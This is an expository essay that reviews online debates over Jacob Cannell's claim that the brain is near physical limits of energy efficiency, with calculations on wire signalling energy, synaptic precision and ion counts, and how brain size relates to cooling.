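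Very thin wires respond more slowly than this because of their resistance, but the voltage along them still changes smoothly, and no section of the wire stores an old bit that the next bit has to overwrite.

Byrnes's cable satisfies Cannell's rule about reliable bits. It needs 0.0012 femtojoules for a millimetre of wire, which is about 7.5 eV, and Cannell requires 1 eV for one bit. The two disagree about whether sending a bit along the wire takes that 1 eV once or a million times.

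Noise adds a random voltage of roughly √(kTZf) to a wire, where Z is the wire's impedance (its resistance to a changing signal) and f is the range of frequencies the receiver detects. For a fast chip, this is a few hundredths of a millivolt. The formula has no term for the wire's length. Byrnes said he would stay sceptical that noise builds up at every step along the wire until someone derived it from the equations in the noise chapter of his electronics textbooks.

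### Ethernet and coaxial cable

Long cables gave the thread its best test. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, had noticed under the original post that 10-gigabit Ethernet runs over 100 metres of copper with 2 to 5 watts of electronics at each end. At the upper figure,

5 W / (10¹⁰ bits/s × 10¹¹ nm) = 5 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit per nanometre,

or 5 femtojoules per millimetre. Kwa compared this with the 250 or so that the tile model would give for a signal of 2.5 volts.

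Cannell answered that a thicker, well-insulated cable can use less energy per metre, but that the saving grows only with the logarithm of the thickness and the cable takes up far too much room. Room does matter in a brain, where fitting a million kilometres of wiring into a litre leaves each fibre a cross-section of about one square micrometre. But this defence makes the minimum a consequence of limited space rather than of the physics of signalling, and it doesn't explain why Ethernet can use less energy than a limit that was supposed to apply to every nanometre of ordinary wire.

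He later gave a second explanation, that Ethernet runs close to the Landauer energy and relies on whole chips to correct the errors, and that a designer couldn't add such chips to every tiny wire. He said he would change his mind at once if anyone found an ordinary room-temperature wire link measured at less than 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, or 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

Byrnes proposed coiling 30 metres of fast Ethernet cable inside an insulated box, sending 40 gigabits a second through it and measuring the heat. At Cannell's threshold of 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, the cable would give off 2.4 watts. Byrnes expected less than 0.05, because four pairs of wires at 1 volt carry no more power than that. Nobody in the thread reported doing the experiment, but while looking for specifications Cannell found a 40-gigabit copper cable rated at half a watt over 15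 metres, or about 0.8 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. This was a rating, not the measurement he had asked for, and he wasn't sure the cable reached full speed at full length, but it is still hard to reconcile with his confidence that nobody could get below 2.

Long cables use so little energy for their length because the whole cable doesn't have to be charged for each bit. A bit travels as a short pulse that fills only a few centimetres of cable at any moment, with thousands of others ahead of it and behind it. Signal Integrity Journal's *How Interconnects Work* calculates that a 1-volt signal delivers 10 milliwatts to a 100-ohm line, or 20 including the resistor at the transmitter. At 112 gigabits a second, the speed in the article's example, 20 milliwatts is about 180 femtojoules per bit. The transmitter uses that much whether the line is one centimetre long or ten.

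DaemonicSigil worked out the minimum for such a pulse. Claude Shannon's theorem gives the most bits per second that a channel can carry when a signal of power P competes with noise. With thermal noise of power kTB over a bandwidth B, the energy per bit is

E = kT · x / log₂(1 + x), where x = P / kTB.

The energy needed per bit is smallest when the signal is very weak, and the minimum is kT ln 2, the Landauer energy. This minimum applies to the whole line. Distance matters only because cables weaken signals, so the sender has to start with more power or add repeaters along the way. Cannell was right that something has to restore a signal now and then. For typical coaxial cable, DaemonicSigil put the distance between repeaters at about 100 feet.

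Another commenter objected that this formula would apply equally to light, and that the question was how much energy a resistive metal loses. A pseudonymous physicist called spxtr, who works in nanoelectronics, replied with the example of a low-loss coaxial cable. If 1 watt enters 100 metres of this cable at 5 gigahertz, about 8% comes out and the rest heats the cable. Shannon's theorem allows about 160 gigabits a second at that output power, so the heat is a little over 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. With a much weaker signal and a receiver that can wait a very long time for each bit, the minimum for the full 100 metres drops to about a quarter of an electronvolt per bit. In the tile model, a reliable signal uses more than that in the first nanometre of wire.

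| Link | Femtojoules per bit per millimetre | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tile model, 1 eV bits | 100 | Minimum for the wire |
| Chip wire at 1 volt, ½CV² | 65 | Loss each time the wire switches |
| 10-gigabit Ethernet, 100 m | 5 | Electronics at the ends and cable |
| Cannell's threshold | 2 | Whole link |
| 40-gigabit copper cable, 15 m | 0.8 | Rated power of the cable |
| spxtr's coaxial cable | 0.06 | Calculated heat in the cable |
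| Byrnes's 10-millivolt wire | 0.0012 | Calculated energy to charge the wire |

Cannell replied that real coaxial links use 1 to 5 femtojoules, far more than spxtr's figure, but spxtr pointed out that those numbers include powered transceivers at both ends. Cannell then tried to derive the loss from the motion of electrons. His result was about a hundred times lower than what real links use, and he explained the difference with rough guesses about other losses. DaemonicSigil noted that the measured signal loss in a cable already includes all such effects. By then Cannell had said he knew of no strong fundamental reason why a wave in a wire couldn't carry a signal reversibly.

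That remark conceded a lot, because it made "reversible" a label for any link that uses less energy than the limit. Cannell had already predicted that any new low-energy wiring would either fail or turn out to use a reversible mechanism. Byrnes found it odd that Cannell would let light carry bits below the limit but not electrical signals in a wire, since both are electromagnetic waves travelling along a guide.

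### Why chips waste energy on their wires

If wires can work at a millivolt, Cannell's question about the industry needs an answer. Byrnes answered it in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. His main idea, which he credited to the Berkeley engineer Eli Yablonovitch, is that a wire and a transistor need very different voltages.

A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, and thermal noise pushes some electrons over it. This leak falls exponentially as the barrier rises, just as the error rate of a bit does, so cutting it tenfold at room temperature takes at least another 60 millivolts. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch off properly, while a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to be twenty times the wire's own noise. Chip designers use one voltage for both because that is by far the easiest option. The wires therefore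 run at about 700 times the voltage they need, and since the energy loss depends on the square of the voltage, they use about 500,000 times the energy they need.

Byrnes then estimated how much energy wires should lose if designers keep doing this. With a capacitance per metre of ten times ε₀, his numbers give about 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, at the low end of Cannell's range. Both theories therefore predict roughly what chips use today, so the match doesn't favor either one. The noise Cannell worried about is real, but it sets the voltage of the switch at the end of the wire.

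To use the saving, an engineer has to connect low-voltage wires to something that can compute. Byrnes listed two kinds of solution. The first keeps ordinary transistors and puts a tiny voltage converter in front of each. A group at IBM worked on a converter made of two piezoelectric blocks, which change shape under a voltage and produce a voltage when squeezed. A small voltage on one block makes it squeeze the other, which produces a larger voltage. IBM seems to have dropped the project. The second kind of solution is a switch that works at a few millivolts. A microscopic mechanical arm could carry a hundred or a thousand electron charges, so a small voltage would move it with enough force to overcome thermal noise, but such arms tend to stick. Other groups have tried transistors that rely on quantum tunnelling, and magnetic switches whose "off" state still lets too much current through.

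Yablonovitch's research centre received $50 million over ten years from the US National Science Foundation to pursue this programme. Byrnes took the grant as a sign that the physics had survived expert scrutiny, but he was not "particularly holding [his] breath" for products. Chip makers would have to build billions of these devices on every chip without raising the price or lowering the yield. His claim of a millionfold saving is therefore about what physics allows, and he gave no date for achieving it.

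### What each side gave up

A commenter on Byrnes's post went back to the papers by Cavin and Zhirnov from which Cannell had taken the tiles. The papers describe a chip whose switches are as small and as tightly packed as possible. Each switch has to pass its output to about four others, and Cavin and Zhirnov calculated how many electrons it must send out for each of the four to have a better than even chance of receiving one. The energy came to roughly one switching energy per tile of wire. They used that as a convenient approximation for very short connections, but for long wires they used the same capacitance formula as Byrnes.

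The commenter concluded that Cannell had misread a shortcut for crowded switches as a theory of how signals travel. Cannell didn't dispute the commenter's reading of the papers in his reply. If that reading is right, the tile model's own source doesn't support using it for the wires that use most of the energy.

Cannell replied that part of the confusion came from his "regrettable use of *fundamental*" in the original post. He now described the limit as a trade-off between energy and space. A machine that represents each bit with a single electron can pack its wires as tightly as possible but uses more energy. One that uses bigger signals can "somewhat easily" save energy but needs more space. He suggested that carbon nanotubes, in which electrons travel about a thousand times further between collisions than in copper, might lower the energy to 10⁻²² joules per bit per nanometre, a thousandth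 of his original figure, though he expected them to be much slower. Another commenter thought he was walking back some of his stronger statements.

Byrnes made some concessions too. He said that sending a bit might always take some fixed energy, perhaps 20 kT, however short the wire. He called the agreement between Cannell's model and real chips a remarkable coincidence, though less remarkable than it looked. When a reader pointed out that Intel's chip wires have about fifteen times the capacitance he had first assumed, he raised his estimate, which brought it closer to Cannell's. But he didn't accept that the mean free path was relevant, because two metal wires can have the same resistance even if one has many electrons of low mobility and the other has fewer, more mobile ones, and nobody could tell the wires apart with ordinary electrical equipment.

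### Nerve fibres and copper

Cannell's remaining argument was that evolution and human engineers, working separately and with different materials, had arrived at similar energies for sending a signal, which he thought was evidence of a hard trade-off between energy and space. He estimated that the thinnest nerve fibres use about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and that fibres wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation, use about 5. Chip wires and coaxial cables fall in much the same range.

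The capacitance formula also fits nerve fibres, without any tiles. A cell membrane has a capacitance of about 0.01 farads per square metre, so a bare fibre 0.3 micrometres thick has about 9 × 10⁻⁹ farads per metre. This is some seventy times the capacitance of a chip wire, because the membrane is so thin. But a spike changes the voltage by only about 0.1 volts, a tenth of the change in a chip, so V² is a hundred times smaller. The two differences nearly cancel, and ½CV² comes to about 47 femtojoules per millimetre for each spike. The formula also explains why myelin saves energy, since thicker insulation lowers the capacitance.

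The energies therefore agree only partly by luck, since brains and chips both need switches that operate well above thermal noise and thin wires packed close together. Cannell's weaker claim, that these needs push any dense machine with ordinary switches towards similar losses, is reasonable. But the range is wide, and even the brain's own fibres differ twentyfold.

A commenter under *Brain Efficiency* tried to estimate how much energy a different material could save. Copper conducts about a hundred million times better than the salt water inside a nerve fibre. Replacing the core of a myelinated fibre with a copper thread ten thousand times thinner, and filling the rest with insulation, would keep the same resistance and cut both the capacitance and the energy about fourteenfold. For a core one micrometre wide, the thread would be thinner than an atom, so the example doesn't work as stated.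 But the saving depends only on the logarithm of the thread's thickness, so a thread 10 nanometres wide, a size chip makers know how to handle, would still cut the capacitance by a factor of seven or eight.

Cannell answered that the brain's wiring was already near the Landauer limit, so swapping materials was "irrelevant". That conclusion follows only from the tile model. If the capacitance account is right, as the evidence from cables suggests, wires of the brain's size and voltage could use several times less energy than the brain's do. Living cells can't grow copper wires, though, and the commenter admitted that the switches would also have to change.

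Shorter wires would save energy under either theory. The same commenter cited a 2006 Intel article about splitting a processor between two chips stacked face to face, which cut its power use to 46% of the original at the same performance. Cannell had limited his estimate to the brain's existing layout and left open whether a better layout would need less wire.

### Light and superconductors

Cannell had exempted light and superconducting wire from his limit from the start, but dismissed both for use inside chips. He objected that optical parts are huge compared with transistors, because a photon with 1 eV of energy has a wavelength of 1,240 nanometres, about a thousand times that of an electron with the same energy. Light also needs a source at one end and a detector at the other, and these use the same energy however far the signal goes.

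A design study from Yablonovitch and Ming Wu's group at Berkeley, which came up in the forum discussions, described a path to a complete optical link that uses about 1 femtojoule (some 6,000 eV) per bit. By Cannell's figures for wire, such a link would save energy over any distance longer than 6 to 60 micrometres, which is short even on a chip. One commenter guessed that links longer than 100 micrometres make up about half of a chip's wiring. If they also account for half of the wiring's energy, replacing them all with perfect optical links would at most halve that energy. Byrnes disagreed with Cannell about nearly everything else to do with wires but agreed with him about optical links. He knew of no plan for optical links efficient enough to replace more than 90% of the wire on a chip.

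DaemonicSigil couldn't see why Cannell ruled out superconductors, since some already work at liquid-nitrogen temperatures and a designer could cool the computer. Cannell replied that this line of research had "basically petered out and lost to GPUs".

Superconducting wire would save little energy in an ordinary chip. The loss of ½CV² doesn't depend on the wire's resistance, so with zero resistance the same energy would turn into heat in the transistor that drives the wire. To save energy, a designer also has to replace the transistors with superconducting switches that work at very low voltages. The superconducting memory bit that Amir described is one such device, but even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at −269°C, compared with about 3 at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. A superconducting link that cold must therefore use at least 70 times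 less energy than copper to save any energy overall.

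## Do synapses use more energy than their work requires?

Cannell's energy budget for the brain covers synapses as well as wiring. When a spike reaches a synapse, the sending neuron may release a packet, or vesicle, of neurotransmitter molecules. These drift across a narrow gap and open channels in the receiving neuron, letting in ions that shift its voltage. Both cells then use energy to restore their original state. Cannell argued that no conventional machine could do the same work on much less energy, and Yudkowsky thought this couldn't possibly be true.

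### Counting charge carriers

The estimate in *Brain Efficiency* starts with about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive a spike once every two seconds. That gives 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, though Cannell allows for as many as 10¹⁵. He treats each operation as roughly one multiplication of the incoming signal by the synapse's strength, or "weight". A spike is all or nothing, but he argues that neurons can convey graded values through the timing of several spikes.

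An analog device represents a number by an amount of something, such as the number of ions that cross a membrane. Thermal noise sends some carriers the wrong way, so the count varies. Cannell takes the precision b, in bits, to be the logarithm of the number of carriers N minus the entropy of this noise. If each carrier goes wrong with probability p, that is about

b = log₂ N − ½ log₂(2πe N p(1 − p)).

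The brain's signals are about 70 millivolts, which makes p at least 0.06. At that value 2πe p(1 − p) is almost exactly 1, and the formula shrinks to

b = ½ log₂ N, or N = 2²ᵇ.

Each extra bit of precision therefore takes four times as many carriers. Eight bits take 65,536, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At a little under 0.1 eV per carrier, one multiplication needs about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, or 6,000 eV. The whole brain needs between 0.1 and 1 watt.

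Cannell compared this figure with published designs for analog AI chips. Most used around 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation at less than 8 bits of precision, and the best came near 10⁻¹⁵ joules, but only at less than 4 bits. His minimum is therefore hard for real analog hardware to meet.

### The same multiplication in digital form

DaemonicSigil objected that physics doesn't require multiplication to use analog signals. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs less than 2 × 8 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV, because a machine that discards both inputs erases only 16 bits. This is almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. DaemonicSigil added that if the brain makes some use of the noise in its signals, a machine can get random bits from its surroundings and even gain a little energy by absorbing them.

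Cannell called the digital figure "nonsense" because it used the wrong energy per bit and didn't account for how engineers build and wire real multipliers. For example, a textbook circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has 64 AND gates and 56 adders, or roughly 2,000 transistors. At 1 eV per transistor, with ten times as much for wiring (Cannell's usual allowance), it needs about 20,000 eV. That is somewhat more than the analog device needs, which fits his remark that digital multipliers start to become more efficient than analog ones at around 8 bits.

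The figures of 0.32 and 20,000 eV differ by a factor of about 60,000. Assuming 1 eV for a reliable bit accounts for a factor of about 50 and the wires for another 10, and critics had good arguments against treating either as a physical limit. The remaining factor of about 125 comes from intermediate results, which the circuit overwrites every time it runs. A multiplier could avoid that loss only by computing reversibly. DaemonicSigil's figure is therefore a sound limit, but not for the conventional machines Cannell had in mind.

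He also argued that, besides multiplying, a synapse stores the weight, decodes the timing of spikes, amplifies the signal and adjusts the weight as the brain learns. He estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do all this, and would use between 100,000 and a million electronvolts, including the wiring.

### Yudkowsky's sanity check

Yudkowsky addressed this question in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. He wrote that he was confused about how anyone could calculate that the brain is within three orders of magnitude of maximum thermodynamic efficiency. About 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry each spike across a synapse, and the cell has to collect them again. Thousands of ions flow in through the membrane, and the cell has to pump them back out. Each of these steps is irreversible. He had skimmed *Brain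 Efficiency* without checking its numbers and found nothing in it that addressed this "sanity check".

Cannell replied with a list of the synapse's jobs, and said that an analog multiplier uses many charge carriers to make its signal stand out from the noise. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't explain how thousands of irreversible operations per spike could be anywhere near the limit. Cannell then said the answer depends on what a synapse computes. He said a synapse that only combined two bits would use many orders of magnitude more energy than it needed, but he thought it was easy to show that synapses do far more. In his last comment in the exchange, Yudkowsky said that none of this explained why the "10,000-fold redundancy" of molecules and ions was necessary.

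Trying to help, another reader asked Cannell whether he meant that pumping one more ion does about one bit of meaningful work. Cannell wasn't sure what the reader meant and went back to discussing the synapse's jobs. His own formula implies that the answer is no, since ten thousand carriers together represent only about 6.6 bits. The large number is there to average out the noise. Any analog device gets its precision from this kind of redundancy, so a high molecule count doesn't by itself prove waste.

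A later commenter asked whether multiplying to two decimal places could really take 100,000 times the energy of erasing a bit, and called the idea "utterly wack". Cannell claimed less in his reply than in his original post. He believed synapses were "reasonably efficient in a pareto tradeoff sense", meaning a designer couldn't save much energy without giving up something else, such as size or speed. He wasn't certain that they were close to the physical limit on efficiency, even the limit for irreversible machines.

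The physicist spxtr, who had just given up arguing with Cannell about wires, wrote that Yudkowsky also seemed to have made a point and received no answer. In spxtr's view, anyone can imagine a computer that uses less energy than pumping tens of thousands of ions across membranes and back, so nobody needs to study the details, just as with a perpetual motion machine. Another commenter objected that a sanity check can show that an argument implies something false, but it can't consist of finding the conclusion unbelievable.

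Unlike a perpetual motion machine, an efficient brain would not break a law of physics, so the comparison fails. The pumping proves that the brain is far above the Landauer limit, but Cannell never denied this. Whether a small, fast device could work with far fewer ions depends on what the ions are doing.

### What the ions do

In *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain*, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin (2001) added up the energy that a rodent's neurons use, measured in molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. They estimated that a vesicle holds about 4,000 neurotransmitter molecules. When a synapse releases one vesicle's contents, nearly 400,000 sodium ions enter the receiving neuron, and pumping them out takes most of the roughly 140,000 ATP that the receiving side uses. The sending side uses about another 24,000, including the ATP needed to recycle the neurotransmitter.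 At about half an electronvolt per ATP, the total is about 80,000 electronvolts, thirteen times Cannell's minimum.

Most of the energy therefore goes on the ions in the receiving cell, and the cell's size largely explains why it needs so many. A neuron's membrane is a capacitor, like the wires on a chip, and a typical one in the cortex holds about 100 picofarads. To raise its voltage by half a millivolt, a synapse has to supply

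Q = CV = 10⁻¹⁰ × 0.0005 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ coulombs,

or about 300,000 ions. Cannell had noticed that his 100,000 carriers roughly matched published counts of ions and took this as support for his model, but the capacitance gives a similar number without any assumption about precision. It also suggests that a smaller receiver would need fewer ions. Yudkowsky was right that the multiplication doesn't require them all, and Cannell was right that a synapse also has to work as an amplifier.

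In at least some neurons, computation becomes less precise when fewer ions flow through the synapses. In *Neocortex Saves Energy by Reducing Coding Precision during Food Scarcity*, Padamsey and colleagues (2022) restricted the food of mice and recorded from neurons in their visual cortex. The synaptic currents shrank, which saved 29% of the ATP used at synapses, and the neurons still fired at their usual rate. But the neurons became about a third less selective about the angle of the lines they responded to, and the mice got worse at fine visual discrimination.

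Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter* (2019) reports the neuroscientist's view that a model of a synapse probably doesn't need to follow each neurotransmitter molecule as it diffuses. He also thought that the layout of the receptors on the receiving side was optimized for diffusion.

### Is 8-bit precision justified?

Cannell's result depends heavily on his choice of 8 bits, because each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of carriers. He admitted that the choice might look arbitrary and gave three reasons for it. Artificial neural networks seemed to need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn, measurements of hippocampal synapses gave a mean of around 5 bits, and digital multipliers overtake analog ones at about 8 bits. The third reason is about circuits and isn't evidence of what synapses do.

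The measurements come from pairs of synapses that connect the same two neurons. Both synapses in a pair have received the same signals, so they should have grown to the same size, and any difference shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity* (Bartol et al., 2015) found that such pairs in a rat's hippocampus matched closely enough to allow 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat et al., 2024) used a different method and found 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

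At 5 bits, Cannell's formula requires 1,024 carriers and about 100 eV, 64 times less than at 8 bits. He anticipated this objection, writing that synapses vary in precision and that a few very precise ones dominate the average because energy rises so steeply with each bit. This answers the objection only in part, because if a tenth of all synapses worked at 8 bits and the rest at 5, the average would still be about nine times lower than his figure.

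All of this concerns how precisely a synapse stores its weight. A single spike conveys much less. In Attwell and Laughlin's budget, only one spike in four releases a vesicle at a given synapse, and the other three have no effect there. After n spikes, the relative error in the synapse's average output is therefore about

√(0.75 / 0.25n) = √(3/n),

and bringing it down to one part in 256 takes almost 200,000 spikes. At one spike a second, that is more than two days. Neurons get usable signals by adding up thousands of synapses, each of them very noisy.

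Cannell wrote in the prize thread that most of the precision is needed for storage, because a weight has to accumulate many noisy updates. That is plausible, but a stored weight needs energy mainly when it changes, whereas the ions flow with every transmission. AI developers now separate storage from computation in the same way. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers trained a language model with 12 billion weights, doing most of the multiplications at 4 bits but storing the weights at much higher precision. The model performed about as well as one trained at 8 bits.

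An AI chip engineer in the prize thread asked whether synapses might have only 4 bits of real precision. If so, a digital machine with a few more bits could outperform the brain on the same power. Cannell answered that AI hardware was moving down from 32 bits and would probably end up at "4b or so, similar to the brain". Under his formula, 4 bits require only 256 carriers.

The evidence therefore doesn't justify 8 bits for a typical synaptic operation. Five bits is a reasonable estimate for the stored weight, and one bit or less for a single spike. This correction weakens Cannell's case, because a less precise synapse should need less energy.

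### Five baselines for one synapse

Cannell estimates that the brain uses 10 watts to perform 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 620,000 eV, for each operation. At 20 watts, a more usual estimate of the brain's power, each operation uses twice as much energy. The table compares these figures with five possible minimums for the energy per operation.

| Minimum for one operation | Energy (eV) | Brain's use at 10 W | Brain's use at 20 W |
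|---|---|---|---|
| Digital circuit for all of a synapse's jobs, with wiring | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.6 to 6 times the minimum | 1.2 to 12 times |
| Analog multiplication, 8 bits | 6,000 | 100 times | 200 times |
| Analog multiplication, 5 bits | 100 | 6,000 times | 12,000 times |
| Digital multiplication, 8 bits, erasing only its inputs | 0.32 | 2 million times | 4 million times |
| Erasing one bit | 0.0185 | 34 million times | 67 million times |

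If the minimum is the energy of a multiplication or a single erasure, the gap ranges from two to almost eight orders of magnitude. In the first row, the brain's energy use can even fall below the supposed minimum, which shows that Cannell's digital estimate is not a limit on synapses. The gap in the 8-bit analog row is wider than the factor of ten he claimed, mainly because the table attributes all of the brain's energy use to synapses, including the energy used for wiring and upkeep.

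Yudkowsky's factor of half a million corresponds to a minimum of between 1.2 and 2.5 eV, or roughly 70 to 130 bit erasures, per operation. That is a reasonable amount for a low-precision multiplication. A measurement from biology gives a similar ratio. In *The Metabolic Cost of Neural Information*, Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson (1998) found that sending one bit across a synapse in a blowfly's eye takes about 10,000 ATP molecules. This is nearly 300,000 times the Landauer limit.

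Cannell replied to the larger figures by considering a millionfold energy saving. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second on a hundred-thousandth of a watt would have 0.06 eV for each operation, enough to erase about three bits. He concluded that only a fully reversible computer could do this. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, though, the same power could erase about 34 bits per operation, so DaemonicSigil's multiplier would have just enough energy.

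### How many operations does the brain perform?

The answer therefore depends on the number of operations, which nobody knows well. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic steps for each spike, he got a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ steps a second, and he thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Peter Lennie (2003) concluded from the energy supply that neurons in the human cortex can sustain an average of only about 0.16 spikes a second. With Cannell's number of synapses, that rate gives about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second, which makes the gaps in the table three times wider.

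Cannell also used his minimum energy per operation to argue against researchers who think the brain computes far more than he does. At 6,000 eV per operation, 10 watts can power at most 10¹⁶ operations a second, which rules out the top of Carlsmith's range if every operation is an 8-bit multiplication. One commenter at first thought the brain was close to maximum efficiency. After trying to redo an old calculation, the commenter decided that a millionfold saving was plausible for some estimates of the brain's computation but not for others.

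Another objection was that synaptic operations are the wrong thing to count. A comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* called them "fundamentally incomparable" with a computer's arithmetic operations per second. A chip rated at a million multiplications a second can multiply any million pairs of numbers a user supplies, but nobody can give a brain arbitrary numbers to multiply. A critic in the prize thread compared the brain to a container of gas, whose particles might take 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second to simulate but aren't doing arithmetic themselves. On this view, Cannell had at most estimated the energy needed to imitate every synapse, and human thought might not require that.

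Cannell answered that people rate GPUs by raw capacity even when a program wastes most of it, and that how well the brain uses its synapses is a question about software. The distinction is fair, but it narrows his conclusion, because a brain with efficient synapses is still inefficient if the same thinking could be done with far fewer synaptic operations.

### How much of the brain's energy goes to synapses?

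*Updated Energy Budgets for Neural Computation in the Neocortex and Cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) revised the 2001 figures after experiments showed that spikes use less energy than Attwell and Laughlin had assumed. In the revised estimates for the cortex, currents in the receiving neuron use 50% of the energy for signalling, spikes use 21%, and keeping neurons at their resting voltage uses 20%.

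William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) divided the energy differently and reached a very different result in *Communication Consumes 35 Times More Energy Than Computation in the Human Cortex*. They counted spikes and neurotransmitter release as communication, which uses 3.5 watts, leaving only 0.1 watts for computation.

That 0.1 watts equals Cannell's lower estimate for all the brain's synapses, so on this budget, computation in the cortex uses about as little energy as he thought possible. Yet Levy and Calvert also calculated that a neuron's computational efficiency is a hundred million times worse than the theoretical best. If their budget is right, more efficient synapses alone would save the cortex very little energy, because nearly all its signalling energy goes to sending messages between neurons.

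## Could a machine as capable as a brain be smaller, cooler or faster?

Cannell defends the brain's size and speed as well as its energy use. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that a much smaller brain would overheat, and that a much faster one would also overheat unless it gave up most of its memory.

### The smallest possible brain

Cannell estimates the minimum size by counting charge carriers again. An 8-bit synapse needs about 100,000 of them, and he allows roughly a cubic nanometre for each. If a tenth of the brain's synapses are that precise, they need about two cubic millimetres. A million kilometres of wire one nanometre thick adds another cubic millimetre, bringing the total to about three. The brain fills about a litre, which is over 300,000 times this minimum volume and makes it about 70 times wider.

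Cannell rounds the figure up to 100 and treats it as an upper bound, because wires that thin would have too much resistance to carry fast signals over long distances, and the estimate leaves out everything that keeps cells alive. He thinks the brain is more likely about 10 times wider than it has to be.

He then asks how hot a smaller brain would get. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a black surface of area A at absolute temperature T radiates a power P given by

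P/A = σT⁴,

where σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. A brain with a tenth of the radius has a hundredth of the surface. At the same power, each square metre must shed a hundred times as much heat, so the temperature rises by the fourth root of 100, or 3.16.

Cannell calculates the brain's heat output as 10 watts spread over 0.01 square metres. That is a kilowatt per square metre, about the strength of sunlight on the ground, and he says it would be enough to boil the blood. A brain ten times smaller would reach about 1,180 kelvin. One a hundred times smaller would reach about 3,750 kelvin, which he compares to the surface of the sun.

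The surface area given for the brain is wrong. A one-litre sphere has a surface of 0.048 square metres, and the 10-centimetre radius that Cannell gives elsewhere would make it 0.126. With the one-litre figure, a 10-watt brain alone in empty space would cool to about −27°C (246 kelvin) and freeze. The 3.16-fold rise in temperature doesn't depend on the starting area, though, so a brain with a tenth of the radius would still reach nearly 780 kelvin.

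A bigger problem is that the law gives the temperature of an object that loses heat only by radiation. But blood carries heat out of the brain, and a chip passes its heat to a metal block and then to air or water. When a reader asked in 2022 why the law was in the post, Cannell said it showed how hot the brain would get without active cooling, and that this was "not a serious cooling challenge". Another reader pointed out that a small computer can pump its heat to a large radiator somewhere else. Cannell agreed that the human body partly does this already, and guessed that it gains perhaps a factor of ten.

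His own figures suggest that heat would not stop an engineer from shrinking the brain. Ordinary fans and metal fins can cool GPUs, and he says 2021 GPUs give off close to a million watts per square metre. By his numbers, a brain ten times smaller would give off a tenth as much heat per square metre.

### Does a smaller brain run hotter?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made the fullest case against this part of Cannell's argument, in the prize thread and elsewhere. He analysed cooling by conduction instead of radiation. In conduction, the heat crossing each square metre is proportional to the temperature difference divided by the distance the heat travels. He combined this with Cannell's claim that a wire's energy use is proportional to its length.

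Halving every dimension of a brain halves the length of each wire, which halves the power. The surface shrinks to a quarter, so each square metre has to pass twice as much heat. But the heat has half as far to go, so the same temperature difference drives twice the flow through each square metre. Wentworth concluded that shrinking a brain might not raise its temperature. He wasn't confident that the shorter distance would have this effect, and said that if it didn't, halving the size would at worst double the temperature difference between the brain and its coolant.

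Cannell objected that only the wiring would use less energy in a smaller brain. A synapse does the same work however close its neighbours are, and he thinks synapses and wiring need similar amounts of energy. If so, shrinking the radius tenfold would increase the heat per square metre of surface tenfold from the wiring and a hundredfold from the synapses.

A standard formula shows how these two arguments fit together. If a solid ball of radius R produces heat evenly throughout and loses it at the surface, its centre is hotter than its surface by

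ΔT = P / (8πkR),

where k is the material's thermal conductivity. If P shrinks in proportion to R, the difference stays the same, as Wentworth said. If P stays fixed, a tenfold smaller ball has a tenfold larger difference. With half the power in wiring and half in synapses, the difference grows by a factor of 5.5.

The material matters much more than this. Without blood flow, a litre of brain tissue producing 10 watts would be about 13°C hotter at the centre than at the surface. Shrinking it to a tenth of its width at the same power would raise the difference to nearly 130°C, enough to kill the tissue. Silicon conducts heat about 300 times better than tissue, so the difference in a silicon ball of that smaller size would be less than half a degree.

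Cannell's other objection was that a given amount of coolant can absorb only so much heat, and he argued that the flow a pump can push through a machine depends on the machine's surface area. This does set a limit, but it allows far more cooling than a 10-watt brain needs. Water that warms by 10°C can carry away 10 watts at a flow of a quarter of a gram per second. A commenter under *Brain Efficiency* imagined water moving at 100 metres a second through branching pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres. If it warmed from 0 to 100°C, it would remove 400 megawatts, though this isn't a practical design because getting the water moving that fast would take 5 megawatts.

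Cannell agreed that the brain is nowhere near the technological limits of active cooling, but added that an animal with 20 watts for its brain has little energy to spare for pumping. He also said that the relation between size and temperature was not one of his core claims, so correcting it would probably not change his conclusion much.

Wentworth saw this as an example of a wider problem. He argued that the claim was true of a computer in a vacuum with no cooling, but Cannell had left out that qualification, and with it the claim has little bearing on AI, because an AI that designed computers would include pumps to cool them. One reader suggested, more charitably, that the brain is as big as it is because cooling takes a lot of an animal's resources, and not because evolution missed an easy improvement. Wentworth tentatively accepted this, but replied that a constraint on animals doesn't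 limit engineers unless it applies to their machines too.

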